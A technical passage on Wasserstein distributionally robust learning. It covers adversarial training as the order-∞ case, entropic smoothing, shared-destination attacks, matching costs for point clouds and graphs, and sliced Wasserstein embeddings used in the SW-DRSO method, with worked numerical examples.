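Adversarial training, in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues made standard in 2018, lets an attacker move every input by up to ε and trains the network on the results. Bai, He and colleagues explain in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* why this is the Wasserstein problem with order p = ∞. The distance of order ∞ is the longest move in the transport plan, so a ball of radius ε gives every sample its own limit of ε. Under a finite order, the samples share one limit, so an attacker can move images that need little change only slightly and move others further.

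Suppose a classifier is right about four images, which lie at distances 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 from the nearest inputs that it gets wrong. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can do the following:

| Order | Budget | Images made wrong | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.1 for each image | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | Squared distances total 0.04 | 2.69 | 33% |
| 1 | Distances total 0.4 | 3.13 | 22% |

The fractions arise because the attacker can move part of an image's probability. For the same ε, the shared budget is never worse for the attacker, who can still move every image by the same amount.

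Bai and colleagues build an attack from the small-radius rule that moves each sample in proportion to a power of its gradient size. For order ∞ that power is zero, so all images move equally far. If the limit on movement applies to each pixel separately, every pixel changes by the full amount in the direction that raises the loss. This attack is the fast gradient sign method, and repeating it in small steps gives the projected gradient attack used by Madry and colleagues.

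With a shared budget, the usual training loss is a poor guide for the attacker. It keeps rising after an image is misclassified, so the attack wastes budget on that image. Bai and colleagues replace it with a loss that is zero for misclassified images and otherwise depends on the gap between the scores of the correct class and the runner-up. In tests on the image collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, the new loss produced stronger attacks than the standard ones.

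They also estimate accuracy under attack without carrying out the attack. Let V(0) be the average loss on clean images, V(ε) the worst expected loss in the ball, and W the average loss on images that the network already gets wrong. For small ε,

accuracy under attack ≥ clean accuracy × (W − V(ε)) / (W − V(0)), approximately

Suppose the average loss is 0.2 on correctly classified images and 3 on misclassified ones, and clean accuracy is 90%, so V(0) = 0.48. If the worst expected loss V(ε) is 0.76, the formula gives an accuracy under attack of 90% × 2.24/2.52 = 80%. It assumes that an attack changes the share of misclassified images but hardly changes the average loss within either group. The estimate is quick to compute because a gradient penalty approximates V(ε). This approximation is reliable only for small radii, so the estimate does not certify a network against an attack of a given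 size.

### Averaging over sampled points

Entropic smoothing replaces the highest peak with a weighted average over random points. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, replace each supremum with

η log E[ exp( (ℓ(x') − λ c(x_i, x')) / η ) ]

where x' follows a normal distribution around x_i with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The number η, called the temperature, controls the smoothing. If three equally likely points score 0, 1 and 3, the formula gives 1.41 at η = 10, 2.07 at η = 1 and 2.89 at η = 0.1. It moves from the plain average, 1.33, towards the maximum, 3. The gradient is an average of the gradients at the sampled points, with much more weight on points that score highly.

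Jie Wang, Rui Gao and Yao Xie put the entropy into the transport distance itself, in a method called Sinkhorn distributionally robust optimisation. This spreads the worst case over many points instead of a few. SkWDRO, a Python library, uses entropic smoothing to make existing models robust without a separate derivation for each loss.

For a given λ, the smoothed value never exceeds the true supremum and can fall below it, so it is not a safe upper bound on the worst case. A lower temperature reduces this bias but lets a few sampled points dominate the average, which makes the gradient noisier. Villuendas and colleagues' bound on the gradient's variance contains the factor exp(4m/η), where m is the largest absolute loss. For m = 1, the factor is about 55 at η = 1 and above 10^17 at η = 0.1, though the actual noise may be far lower than the bound suggests.

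Sampling also becomes harder in high dimension. Normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates has an average squared length of σ²d. With a squared Euclidean ground cost, the theory requires the squared radius ε² to be larger than this. If d = 100 and σ = 0.1, the radius must exceed 1. A smaller σ allows smaller radii, but the noise then covers less of the space around each sample.

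Villuendas and colleagues use smoothing for decisions with complicated constraints, such as routing traffic through a road network. Most gradient methods step outside the feasible set and then project back, which can be slow. Their method, a version of Frank–Wolfe, solves a simpler problem at each step instead. It finds the feasible decision that minimises a linear function given by the current gradient, then moves part of the way towards it. For traffic, finding that decision amounts to finding shortest paths. The method also averages gradients over successive steps to reduce noise, and updates λ together with the decision.

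When the loss is convex in the decision and the set of samples is bounded, they prove that the expected gap to the best smoothed value shrinks like t^(−1/3) after t steps. Halving the gap therefore takes eight times as many steps. The proof bounds the variance of the gradient estimates but has no term for their bias, which disappears only as the number of sampled points grows.

One test used the road network of Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions, 76 links and uncertain travel times. At every step, the method drew 100 points around each of ten training scenarios. On training data, the robust plan had much longer travel times than the plan from empirical risk minimisation. On test data from a different distribution, the robust plan had an average loss of 1.04 million, compared with 1.92 million for the other plan. The second problem was to connect 50 points at the lowest cost when pairs of links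 interact. At each of ten network densities, the robust solution did better on average on shifted data, although its advantage varied between instances.

Villuendas and colleagues designed the shifts themselves and tuned the radius, σ and temperature in validation experiments. The results therefore show that the method can help under a large shift, but not how to choose these settings when the shift is unknown. The researchers also note that empirical risk minimisation can already do well when tight constraints leave only a few feasible solutions. Solutions to the second problem may use fractions of links, so they would need to be rounded for a real network.

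### Letting samples share destinations

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues return to gradient ascent with a small λ and use a link between the searches, which all share the same loss and differ only in the sample from which they measure distance. If two samples could swap destinations and reduce the total transport cost, the swap would be an improvement, because the set of destinations, and so the expected loss, would stay the same. When the moves are optimal, therefore, no exchange of destinations among two or more samples can reduce the total cost, a property called cyclical monotonicity.

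Independent searches can violate it. In an example from the paper, the loss has a hill of height 200 on the right and one of height 500 on the left, and λ = 3. Gradient ascent moves the sample at (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and the sample at (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00), so the two switch sides. Their squared distances add up to 36.6, but swapping their destinations would reduce the total to 28.0.

Sending both samples to the higher hill is even better, because the first sample scores about 126 at its own destination and 415 at the other sample's. The proposed algorithm, "multi-start particle ascent", allows such moves. In each round, it moves every sample in a batch to whichever of the batch's current destinations scores highest on that sample's own search objective, then continues gradient ascent from there. After several rounds and a final reassignment, it updates the weights as usual.

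If each ascent runs until it reaches a stationary point, the destinations stop changing after finitely many rounds. For any positive λ, the probability that the result is close to the true worst case approaches 1 as the batch grows, provided that the samples come from a distribution with positive density everywhere. This is because a large batch is likely to include starting points near the highest peaks. For images with thousands of pixel values, the batch may need far more samples than a computer can process together, and the computation needed for reassignment grows with the square of the batch size.

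Their other algorithm trains a second neural network to compute the destination of any input. They define the destination as the gradient of a convex function, which guarantees cyclical monotonicity. To represent that function they use an "input-convex" network, built so that its output is always convex in its input. Cyclical monotonicity is necessary for the worst case but far from sufficient, since it also holds when every sample stays where it is and there is no attack.

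On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the main results were:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | On corrupted images | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | 93.1% | 0.2% | 81.9% | – |
| Adversarial training | 90.1% | 50.3% | 79.9% | 659 s |
| Independent gradient ascent | 90.1% | 48.9% | 79.2% | 1,320 s |
| Sinkhorn | 90.0% | 49.6% | 79.4% | 6,241 s |
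| Shared destinations | 91.4% | 54.5% | 83.2% | 3,612 s |
| Convex-function network | 91.4% | 57.7% | 82.8% | 4,037 s |

AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks, which here could move each image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.5. The corruptions include noise, blur and weather effects. Independent gradient ascent did no better than ordinary adversarial training, so replacing separate budgets with a Wasserstein penalty brought no gain by itself. The improvement came with the better searches. Wasted transport does not fully explain the ranking, because another sampling method made the most wasteful moves and still did slightly better than independent gradient ascent under AutoAttack.

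The test gives each image a separate budget, although the new methods train against a shared one. The table therefore does not measure how these networks would perform against an attacker who can divide a budget unevenly between images. Bai and colleagues had pointed out the same mismatch between training and testing in earlier work on distributional robustness.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart when the pole's mass and length are uncertain. With only two uncertain quantities, a batch can cover the space of samples far better than it can with images. The convex-function network kept the pole up longest in every test condition, and the method with shared destinations came second. The conditions included heavier and shorter poles and stronger gravity than in training.

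## When each sample is an unordered collection

A laser scanner that records a chair as 1,000 points may list those points in any order. Most of the samples so far had parts in a fixed order, like the pixels of an image, so a plain norm could measure how far each sample moved. On a point cloud, the same norm would put two listings of one chair far apart. A ground cost for collections has to ignore the order. The usual choice is the minimum cost of matching their elements, and computing it is itself a transport problem.

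### Matching as a ground cost

Let S be a collection with elements a_1, …, a_n, and T a collection with elements b_1, …, b_n. The matching cost of order p is

c(S, T) = min over σ of (1/n) Σ ‖a_i − b_σ(i)‖^p

where σ runs over all ways of pairing each element of S with a different element of T. This equals the p-th power of the Wasserstein distance between the two collections when every element has weight 1/n. A transport plan could also split an element's weight, but with equal numbers of equally weighted elements no split is cheaper than the best matching.

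Suppose S contains the points (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), and T contains (0, 4), (2, 0) and (5, 0). The squared distances are:

| From S \ to T | (0, 4) | (2, 0) | (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 16 | 4 | 25 |
| (3, 0) | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| (0, 3) | 1 | 13 | 34 |

Pairing the points in the listed order gives a total of 16 + 1 + 34 = 51. Pairing the closest points first matches (3, 0) with (2, 0) and (0, 3) with (0, 4), which leaves (0, 0) with (5, 0), for a total of 27. The best of the six matchings pairs (0, 0) with (2, 0), (3, 0) with (5, 0) and (0, 3) with (0, 4), for a total of 9. The matching cost of order 2 is therefore 9/3 = 3, and the distance is √3, about 1.73.

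Two collections of ten elements can be matched in 3.6 million ways, and two collections of 1,000 in more than 10^2,500. Solvers don't have to list these matchings, because the problem is a linear program with a special structure. Piening and Beinert (2025), in *Slicing Wasserstein over Wasserstein via Functional Optimal Transport*, report that for n elements the exact calculation takes about n³ log n steps and an entropy-based approximation takes about n² log n. For 1,000 elements, ignoring constant factors, that is 7 billion steps for the exact calculation and 7 million for the approximation.

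One such comparison is quick, but a large dataset has many pairs. With 10,000 clouds of 1,000 points each, there are about 50 million pairs, and comparing them all exactly takes about 3.5 × 10^17 operations. At 10 billion operations a second, this would take about 400 days, while the approximate version would take about ten hours.

### Customers on a time line

Matching takes much less computation when the elements are numbers. The best matching then pairs the smallest with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on, so it can be found by sorting, which takes about n log n steps. For example, the best matching of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 with 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 pairs 0.1 with 0.2, 0.5 with 0.6 and 0.9 with 0.8. Bonet, Cazelles and colleagues (2026), in *Busemann Functions in the Wasserstein Space*, state the general version, which compares the quantiles of the two distributions.

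Gao and Kleywegt relied on this in 2016 for the system that earns 1 for each customer who arrives while it is on. Each of their samples is the set of arrival times on one day, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The distance between two days with the same number of customers is the sum of the gaps between their sorted arrival times. For days with different numbers, they suggest two rules. One pairs the sorted times until the shorter list ends, sums the gaps, and adds 1 for each customer left over. The other ignores the times and uses the larger of the two customer counts as the distance.

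The rule that pairs sorted times can, oddly, make an extra early customer count for more than an extra late one. Suppose the recorded arrivals are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Adding a customer at 0.95 gives a distance of 1, but adding one at 0.05 gives 1.85, because it shifts every later customer to a different partner. A rule that could leave any customer unpaired would give a distance of 1 in both cases.

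These samples need the duality theorem for general spaces because there is no natural halfway point between a day with two customers and a day with five. Gao and Kleywegt use it to show that schedules made of finitely many on-periods are enough, and that the worst case for a given schedule is a linear program. For each recorded customer inside an on-period, the program determines what share of the probability to move past the start or the end, keeping the average distance moved to at most ε. Every customer is worth 1, so the worst case moves the customers nearest to an edge first, until the average distance reaches ε. Removing a customer altogether counts as a distance of at least 1, as much as moving one across the whole day, so removal never does more harm than moving unless the system is always on.

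Suppose there are two recorded days, with arrivals at 0.25 and 0.40 on one and at 0.30 on the other. Running the system costs 2 per unit of time, and ε = 0.05, so nature has a total of 0.1 to spend over the two days. If the system is on from 0.20 to 0.50, the customers are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10 from the nearest edge. Nature pushes out the customer at 0.25 and half the probability of another, which loses 0.75 customers a day. Longer on-periods give:

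| System on | Running cost | Customers lost per day | Worst-case profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 to 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 to 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

A longer on-period costs more to run but keeps customers further from its edges. The greedy rule only evaluates a given schedule, so finding the best start and end times is a separate problem.

In their numerical test, an average of ten customers arrive per day and running the system for a full day costs 10. The arrival rate varies between about 0.9 and 19 customers per unit of time, with peaks at 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The best schedule runs the system whenever the rate exceeds 10, which is from 0 to 0.1, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.9. This schedule earns about 2.9 a day on average, whereas running the system all day breaks even.

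Gao and Kleywegt drew ten days of arrivals from this process. The schedule that minimises the average loss on those days switches the system on only at the recorded instants. It appears to earn about 10 a day but earns nothing on a new day, because the probability that someone arrives at exactly one of roughly 100 instants is zero. The robust schedule avoids this problem, and its on-periods came close to the best ones. The test is a single example without profit figures, and it omits simpler remedies such as estimating the arrival rate from a histogram, which would also avoid isolated instants.

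### Why the search needs no matching

In two or more dimensions, sorting no longer solves the matching problem, so the search for the worst case may have to solve a new matching at every step. Chen and colleagues describe the inner maximisation over collections as typically a discrete problem with "factorial complexity". They also argue that ordinary Wasserstein methods require a lot of computation for collections because these methods need transport costs between individual elements.

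For many problems, however, the matching drops out of the search. Suppose that nature can move the elements of a collection but cannot add or remove any, and that the loss ℓ is permutation-invariant, so it does not depend on the order in which the elements appear. For a sample S, duality leaves the search

sup over T of [ ℓ(T) − λ c(S, T) ]

The matching cost is a minimum over σ, and it enters with a minus sign. The search is therefore the same as

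max over σ of sup over b_1, …, b_n of [ ℓ(b_1, …, b_n) − (λ/n) Σ ‖a_i − b_σ(i)‖^p ]

Now fix one σ and relabel the elements of T, writing b'_i for b_σ(i). The relabelled list contains the same elements, so its loss is the same, and the cost now pairs a_i with b'_i. As the b_i run through all possible lists, so do the b'_i. Every σ therefore gives the same supremum, and the search reduces to

sup over b_1, …, b_n of [ ℓ(b_1, …, b_n) − (λ/n) Σ ‖a_i − b_i‖^p ]

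Each element simply pays for the distance from its own starting point.

For the collection {1, 3}, with the average of the squared elements as the loss, order 2 and λ = 3, the best list is (1.5, 4.5). Its loss is 11.25 and its average squared move is 1.25, so its score is 11.25 − 3 × 1.25 = 7.5. The list (4.5, 1.5) describes the same collection, but pairing it with (1, 3) position by position gives an average squared move of 7.25 and a score of −10.5. Matching would correct that score to 7.5, but it is unnecessary because the search also includes (1.5, 4.5).

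The two searches agree for every λ, so the worst-case loss at every radius is the same whether the ground cost uses matching or the fixed pairing. For a cloud of 1,000 points, evaluating the ground cost with the fixed pairing takes 1,000 distance calculations, while matching takes about 7 billion steps. Any method for ordered samples, such as gradient ascent on the 3,000 coordinates, works without change.

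*Flowing Datasets with Wasserstein over Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Bonet, Vauthier and Korba, 2025) uses a related fact about gradients. If a function of a collection can be written as a formula in its n listed elements, its gradient in Wasserstein geometry at each element is n times the ordinary gradient with respect to that element. Standard software can compute this without solving a transport problem. For {1, 3} and the average of squares, the ordinary gradients are 1 and 3, and multiplying by n = 2 gives 2 and 6. Their root mean square is 4.47, the same gradient penalty as in the earlier example with 1 and 3 as two separate samples.

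The search can still be hard if the loss has several peaks. Gradient ascent may then move two elements to destinations that they should swap, as it did with whole samples in the earlier example. Computing a single matching at the end of the search would detect this and show that the attack's transport cost is lower than the cost computed from the fixed pairing.

### The same argument with a fixed budget

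Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, prove a corresponding result for attacks in which each input has its own budget. They start with any set of reversible transformations that should not affect the meaning of an input, such as reordering a point cloud or rotating a molecule. From an ordinary distance between inputs, they construct one that respects these transformations. Transforming one of the inputs must not change the new distance, and the new distance must never exceed the original one. It must also be the largest function with both properties, which rules out trivial answers such as zero everywhere. The only solution is

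new distance(x, x') = min over transformations g of the original distance between x and g(x')

They call this the action-induced distance. If the action reorders the points in a cloud and the original distance is the square root of the summed squared movements, the action-induced distance is √n times the matching distance of order 2. Allowing rotations and translations as well gives the registration distance, which measures how well two scans fit after the best alignment.

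Schuchardt and colleagues then ask whether a prediction stays the same for every input within distance ε. They prove (Proposition 2) that if the model respects the same transformations as the task, the answer is the same under the original distance and the action-induced one. For collections, any cloud within ε under the action-induced distance has a listing within ε under the original distance. The model gives the same output for every listing, so an attacker gains nothing by reordering the points.

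The result also covers outputs that should change with the input. If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms should rotate with it, so Schuchardt and colleagues undo the rotation before they compare two predictions.

This saves more computation for graphs than for point clouds. The action-induced distance between two graphs is the smallest number of edges that must be added or deleted to make them identical apart from node names. Even deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-hard. But a proof that a suitable network withstands a certain number of changes to the listed edges also covers this distance, so nobody has to compute it.

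They tested the approach on ModelNet40, a collection of point clouds from computer models of 40 kinds of object. For each cloud, they repeatedly added normal noise with standard deviation 0.2 to the coordinates and took a majority vote of the network's predictions. The noise has the same distribution for every point, so the vote does not depend on the points' order. The networks PointNet and DGCNN both exceeded 80% accuracy, and DGCNN made significantly more predictions that were both correct and provably robust. These guarantees hold for the matching distance with high probability, although the method never solves a matching problem.

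### Models that depend on order

If a model's output depends on the order in which it reads the elements, relabelling them can change the loss. Suppose the loss is the value of the first element the model reads, and the model receives {1, 3} as the list (1, 3). The matching cost between (1, 3) and (3, 1) is zero, so reordering the list can raise the loss from 1 to 3 without using any of the transport budget. A search with fixed pairing misses this reordering and reports a worst case that is too low.

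The number of orders is then an obstacle, because a collection of 30 elements has about 2.7 × 10^32 of them and an arbitrary model could behave differently for each one. The simplest remedy is a model that ignores the order by design, for example by averaging over the elements. Schuchardt and colleagues acknowledge that models without the right symmetry, such as vision transformers, sometimes perform better in practice. For point clouds, graphs and molecules, models with the right symmetry are already standard.

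### Words, deletions and insertions

The relabelling argument removes the matching even when the elements come from a fixed vocabulary, but finding the worst case is still a discrete search. Ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10^40 lists. Even if only two of the ten words may be replaced, there are about 4.5 billion possibilities. Gradient ascent on numerical representations of the words avoids checking them all, but it may end at a point that does not correspond to any word. If the loss is a sum of separate terms for the words, each replacement can be chosen separately, which takes only 100,000 evaluations. A neural network that combines the words before making a prediction does not usually allow this.

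Deleting elements raises a similar problem. In the severe tests by Chen and colleagues, corruption affects about 40% of the elements, which would be 12 in a collection of 30. Choosing which 12 to delete gives

30! / (12! · 18!) = 86,493,225 options

At a million evaluations of the model per second, trying every subset takes about a minute and a half for one collection and ten days for 10,000 collections. Training would have to repeat this search as the model changes. The search is combinatorial because it involves choosing a subset, not because of matching. Some models make the choice easy. If the prediction depends on the sum of one score per element, sorting the 30 scores and deleting the 12 that most support the correct answer gives the worst case.

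For each feature, PointNet keeps only the largest value over all the points, so a second copy of a point has no effect. Moving a point onto one that remains is therefore equivalent to deleting it, and a search that only moves points already covers deletions for this network. The transport cost of such a deletion depends on the distance to a remaining point. In a model that averages over points, moving and deleting a point have different effects, because the extra copy counts towards the average.

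Inserting points into a cloud is less of a combinatorial problem. The new points are interchangeable, so the worst-case search only has to cover how many to add and where. Twelve new points in three dimensions add 36 coordinates to the search, which may have many local maxima but does not require choosing among subsets.

The distance between collections must account for both kinds of change. One option is to keep the Wasserstein distance and give every element of a collection equal weight, so that 30 elements have weight 1/30 each and the 29 left after a deletion have weight 1/29. Deleting a point from a dense patch then adds little to the distance, because its weight moves only a short way, while deleting the tip of an aircraft's wing adds more. This is reasonable for sensors that miss points at random in crowded regions, but less so if a whole wing can disappear behind another object. A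 fixed penalty per missing element, as in the arrival-time example, does not depend on position.

For graphs, Schuchardt and colleagues extend several existing proofs of robustness so that adding an edge and deleting an edge can have different weights in the attacker's budget. The earlier proofs either gave each type of change a weight of 1 or ruled it out. With two weights, the calculation involves a knapsack problem, in which the attacker picks the most damaging changes that fit the budget. Standard methods solve this efficiently, so it is sometimes possible to bound the worst case without listing all the options, even for insertions and deletions. These proofs apply only to certain types of graph network.

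### Distances between observed collections

The relabelling argument applies when nature chooses the second collection. If both collections are given, the modeller doesn't know which elements to pair and has to solve a matching problem. This happens when looking for the nearest neighbours of a point cloud, or when measuring how far a damaged dataset is from a clean one to choose a radius.

It also happens in methods that look for the worst case among observed collections. Chen and colleagues build their attacks from neighbours of each sample, and tested different distances for choosing them. On a social-network dataset whose collections range from a few elements to more than 30, one pass through the training data took 17.5 minutes with the Wasserstein distance and 14.2 with Kullback–Leibler. The difference is modest because matching 30 elements takes about 90,000 steps. Matching clouds of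 1,000 points takes about 75,000 times as long.

### Distributions of distributions

When every sample is a collection, the distance between two datasets has two levels. The inner transport problem compares two collections, and the outer one uses those comparisons as its ground cost. Papers from 2025 call the result the Wasserstein over Wasserstein distance. For order 2 and two datasets P and Q, its square is

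min over plans π of Σ π(S, T) W_2(S, T)²

where S runs over the collections in P and T over those in Q. A Wasserstein ball around a dataset of point clouds, with the matching cost of order 2 as its ground cost, is a ball in this distance.

The outer level preserves the grouping of elements. Suppose P contains two pictures of two pixels each, with grey levels {0, 0} and {10, 10}, and Q contains two copies of a picture with levels {0, 10}. Pooling all the pixels makes the datasets identical, with half the pixels at 0 and half at 10. But turning either picture in P into one from Q means changing the grey level of one of its two pixels by 10, a mean squared change of 100/2 = 50. The Wasserstein over Wasserstein distance is therefore √50, about 7.1.

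For two datasets of N collections with n points each, the inner level has N² pairs to compare. Piening and Beinert put this at about N² n² log n steps even with approximate transport. For two datasets of 10,000 clouds with 1,000 points each, exact matching of all 100 million pairs takes about 7 × 10^17 steps, compared with about 10^13 for the outer problem. Computing the distance between two datasets can therefore take far more steps than evaluating the transport cost in the search for the worst case, which uses only pairings that are already known.

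*Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a distance that David Alvarez-Melis and Nicolò Fusi proposed in 2020 for comparing datasets with different labels. Label names alone do not show whether "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bird". Alvarez-Melis and Fusi therefore treat each label as the collection of images that carry it, and compare labels by the transport distance between those collections. The outer transport problem then matches individual images, with a cost that combines the differences between the images and between their labels.

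Suppose two such datasets each have 10,000 images in ten equal classes. Computing the inner distances for all 100 pairs of labels takes about 7 × 10^11 steps. Matching the 10,000 images in one dataset with the 10,000 in the other, at the outer level, takes about 9 × 10^12 steps. A common shortcut replaces each class with a normal distribution, because the Wasserstein distance between normal distributions has an explicit formula. Nguyen and colleagues object that this captures only the mean and covariance of a class, so it may miss other differences.

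Bonet and colleagues also treat a labelled dataset as a distribution over classes, each of which is a collection of images. They use gradients for the individual elements to gradually transform one dataset into another, rather than only measure the distance between them. In a small demonstration, the goal was to turn three collections of 80 points into three target rings. Each collection first formed a ring and then moved as a whole towards one of the targets. The Wasserstein over Wasserstein distance defines the geometry for these moves, but the moves reduce a different measure, which is based on sliced distances and takes less computation.

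They also note that estimating the Wasserstein over Wasserstein distance needs a lot of data, which affects the choice of radius. A cloud of 1,000 points in three dimensions has 3,000 coordinates. If the points can vary freely, the earlier volume argument implies that halving the radius of a ball that contains the true distribution takes about 2^3,000 times as much data. The effective dimension is lower if the clouds come from a limited range of shapes. A radius that only has to protect the choice of model avoids the problem, under the conditions given earlier.

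## Cheaper distances for robust learning on collections

Matching two collections of 1,000 points exactly takes about 7 billion steps, while sorting 1,000 numbers takes about 7,000. The sliced Wasserstein distance replaces exact matching with sorting: it projects both collections onto many lines, matches the projections on each line by sorting, and averages the results. Chen and colleagues based a robust training method for collections on this distance, Sliced-Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Set Optimization (SW-DRSO).

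### Sorting along many lines

Let ω be a direction, meaning a vector of length 1. The projection of an element a onto the line in that direction is the number ω · a. For two collections S and T, the sliced Wasserstein distance of order 2 satisfies

SW(S, T)² = average over all directions ω of W_2(ω · S, ω · T)²

where ω · S is the collection of projected elements. No computer can average over infinitely many directions, so in practice one draws R of them at random. As Tanguy, Chapel and Delon (2025), in *Sliced Transport Plans*, explain, the cost for n elements is then of order R n log n. For 1,000 elements, that is about 220,000 steps with 32 lines and 1.8 million with 256.

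The collections from the earlier matching example, {(0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3)} and {(0, 4), (2, 0), (5, 0)}, have a matching cost of order 2 equal to 3. Their sorted projections onto the horizontal axis are 0, 0, 3 and 0, 2, 5, with a mean squared difference of 8/3. On the vertical axis they are 0, 0, 3 and 0, 0, 4, with a mean squared difference of 1/3. The average over the two axes is 1.5, half the matching cost.

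The sliced distance is smaller because projection shortens moves. A move of length r has a squared projection of r²/d on average over all directions. Keeping the best matching on every line would therefore give the matching cost divided by d, and sorting each line separately can only reduce this. Park and Slepčev (2023), in *Geometry and analytic properties of the sliced Wasserstein space*, credit Nicolas Bonnotte with the resulting bound:

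SW(S, T) ≤ W_2(S, T) / √d

The same radius therefore allows different amounts of change under the two distances. In 128 dimensions, two collections at a sliced distance of 0.1 are at least 1.13 apart under the matching distance.

Slicing also helps when the elements are themselves a random sample, such as points scanned from a surface. Park and Slepčev report that, for a large class of distributions, the sliced distance between n sampled points and their source shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any dimension. The Wasserstein distance shrinks like n^(−1/d) when the dimension d is high.

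### From a collection to a vector

On a single line, the distance between two collections of equal size is the Euclidean distance between their sorted lists, divided by √n. So one can write down the sorted lists for all R lines one after another, divide by √(Rn), and call the result v_S. Then

‖v_S − v_T‖₂ = sliced distance between S and T over these R lines

Naderializadeh, Kolouri and colleagues (2021), in *Set Representation Learning with Generalized Sliced-Wasserstein Embeddings*, use such vectors to avoid solving a new transport problem for every pair of collections. For the earlier dataset of 10,000 clouds with 1,000 points each, sorting along 32 lines takes about 2 billion steps in total. Each of the 50 million comparisons then only requires the Euclidean distance between two vectors with 32,000 entries. At 10 billion operations a second, the comparisons take less than three minutes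 in total, while exact matching would take about 400 days. *SLOSH* (2021) applies the same idea to retrieval, because fast methods for finding nearby vectors then also find similar collections.

Collections of different sizes need vectors of the same length. Chen and colleagues keep H values per line. For a collection of n points, the h-th value is the sorted projection at position nh/H, rounded up. With 1,024 points and H = 128, this keeps every eighth value, including the largest projection on each line but none of the seven smallest. A single stray point therefore affects the result if it falls at the high end of a line, but may have no effect at the low end.

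Amir and Dym (2025), in *Fourier Sliced-Wasserstein Embedding for Multisets and Measures*, map finite collections to Euclidean vectors in a way that preserves transport distances to within constant factors. They also prove that no such map exists for distributions in general.

### Approximating the matching instead

The Sinkhorn algorithm, which Marco Cuturi brought to machine learning in 2013, approximates the matching itself. It starts with a table that has the entry

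exp( −‖a_i − b_j‖² / η )

for every pair of elements, so nearby pairs get large entries. It then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each of them adds up to 1/n. The result is a transport plan in which an element may divide its weight among several partners. The temperature η controls how widely the weight spreads.

Suppose one collection is {(0, 0), (1, 0)} and the other is {(0, 1), (1, 1)}. The better pairing has a transport cost of 1 and the other has a cost of 2. At temperature η = 10, only 52% of each element's weight goes to its nearer partner, and the plan's cost is 1.48. At η = 1 the share is 73% and the cost is 1.27, while at η = 0.1 the plan is almost the exact matching. Lower temperatures usually need more rounds of rescaling. Entropy has a different role here than in the search for the worst case, where it replaced a maximum over possible samples with an average.

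Sinkhorn approaches the true matching cost as η falls, whereas adding lines to slicing only brings its estimate closer to the sliced distance. But Sinkhorn needs a table of n² entries for each pair of collections, which is a million entries for two clouds of 1,000 points. Slicing needs only the sorted lists, and each collection's lists can be reused in all its comparisons.

### What slicing loses

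Unlike Sinkhorn, the sliced distance does not return a transport plan. The elements can fall in a different order along each line, so averaging over lines gives no single pairing that shows which element moved where. Someone who wanted to inspect a damaging collection as a stress test would need that pairing.

Tanguy and colleagues analyse two ways to recover a plan. The first takes the pairing from a single line and measures its cost in the original space. In the example with three points, a line in the direction (0.1, 1) gives the best matching, which costs 3. A line in the direction (1, 0.1) pairs (0, 0) with (0, 4) and (0, 3) with (2, 0), which costs 11. On an exactly horizontal line, (0, 0) and (0, 3) tie, so the cost is 3 or 11 depending on how the software breaks the tie. They remove this ambiguity by taking the lowest-cost plan that agrees with the matching on the line. Searching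 for the best line then gives an upper bound on the matching cost, which is exact when the dimension is large enough relative to the number of points. The second method averages the pairings from many lines, which generally splits each element among several partners.

In *Constrained Sliced Wasserstein Embedding*, NaderiAlizadeh, Salehi and colleagues (2025) use the single-line cost to choose better lines. They train the lines' directions together with the model and penalise lines whose pairings have a high transport cost in the original space. This improved results for models of images, point clouds and protein sequences.

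The sliced distance can also be far smaller than the Wasserstein distance divided by √d. Park and Slepčev consider two parallel line segments, very close together, that slide in opposite directions. The Wasserstein distance from the starting position grows in proportion to the slide. The sliced distance at first grows much more slowly, because the two movements largely cancel in most projections. For a finite collection whose elements move only slightly, however, the sliced distance is the Wasserstein distance divided by √d. A small sliced ball around a point cloud is therefore close to an ordinary matching ball with a rescaled radius.

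Using only a few lines loses more information. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) points out that finitely many projections do not identify a distribution. With 32 lines in 128 dimensions, an element can move any distance in 96 independent directions without changing any projection. If the vector v_S is the model's only input, such a move cannot change its prediction, but differences that matter for the task may also be lost.

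### A separate ball for each collection

SW-DRSO starts from the problem

min over θ of (1/N) Σ max over S' of ℓ(θ, S', y_i), subject to SW(S_i, S') ≤ ε

where y_i is the label of collection S_i. Every collection has its own budget, as in adversarial training, and keeps its label.

Chen and colleagues regard a direct search of this ball as intractable. For collections with a fixed number of elements, Bonnotte's bound gives an easy way to search part of it. If the elements move by a root mean square distance of at most √d ε, the new collection must lie in the sliced ball. Gradient ascent on the elements' positions could therefore be used to find collections with high loss, without sorting or matching elements to check the constraint. This search might miss the worst collection in the ball.

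SW-DRSO instead looks for damaging mixtures of other training collections. In each batch, it works as follows:

1. Represent each element by 128 features and turn each collection S into a vector v_S of sorted projections.
2. For each S, take the K nearest vectors in the batch, or only those within ε if there are fewer.
3. Give these neighbours equal weights β_k = 1/K and form the mixture v̄ = Σ β_k v_k.
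4. Change the weights in the direction that raises the loss of v̄ under the label of S, then project them back so that they are nonnegative and add up to 1. Repeat this a few times.
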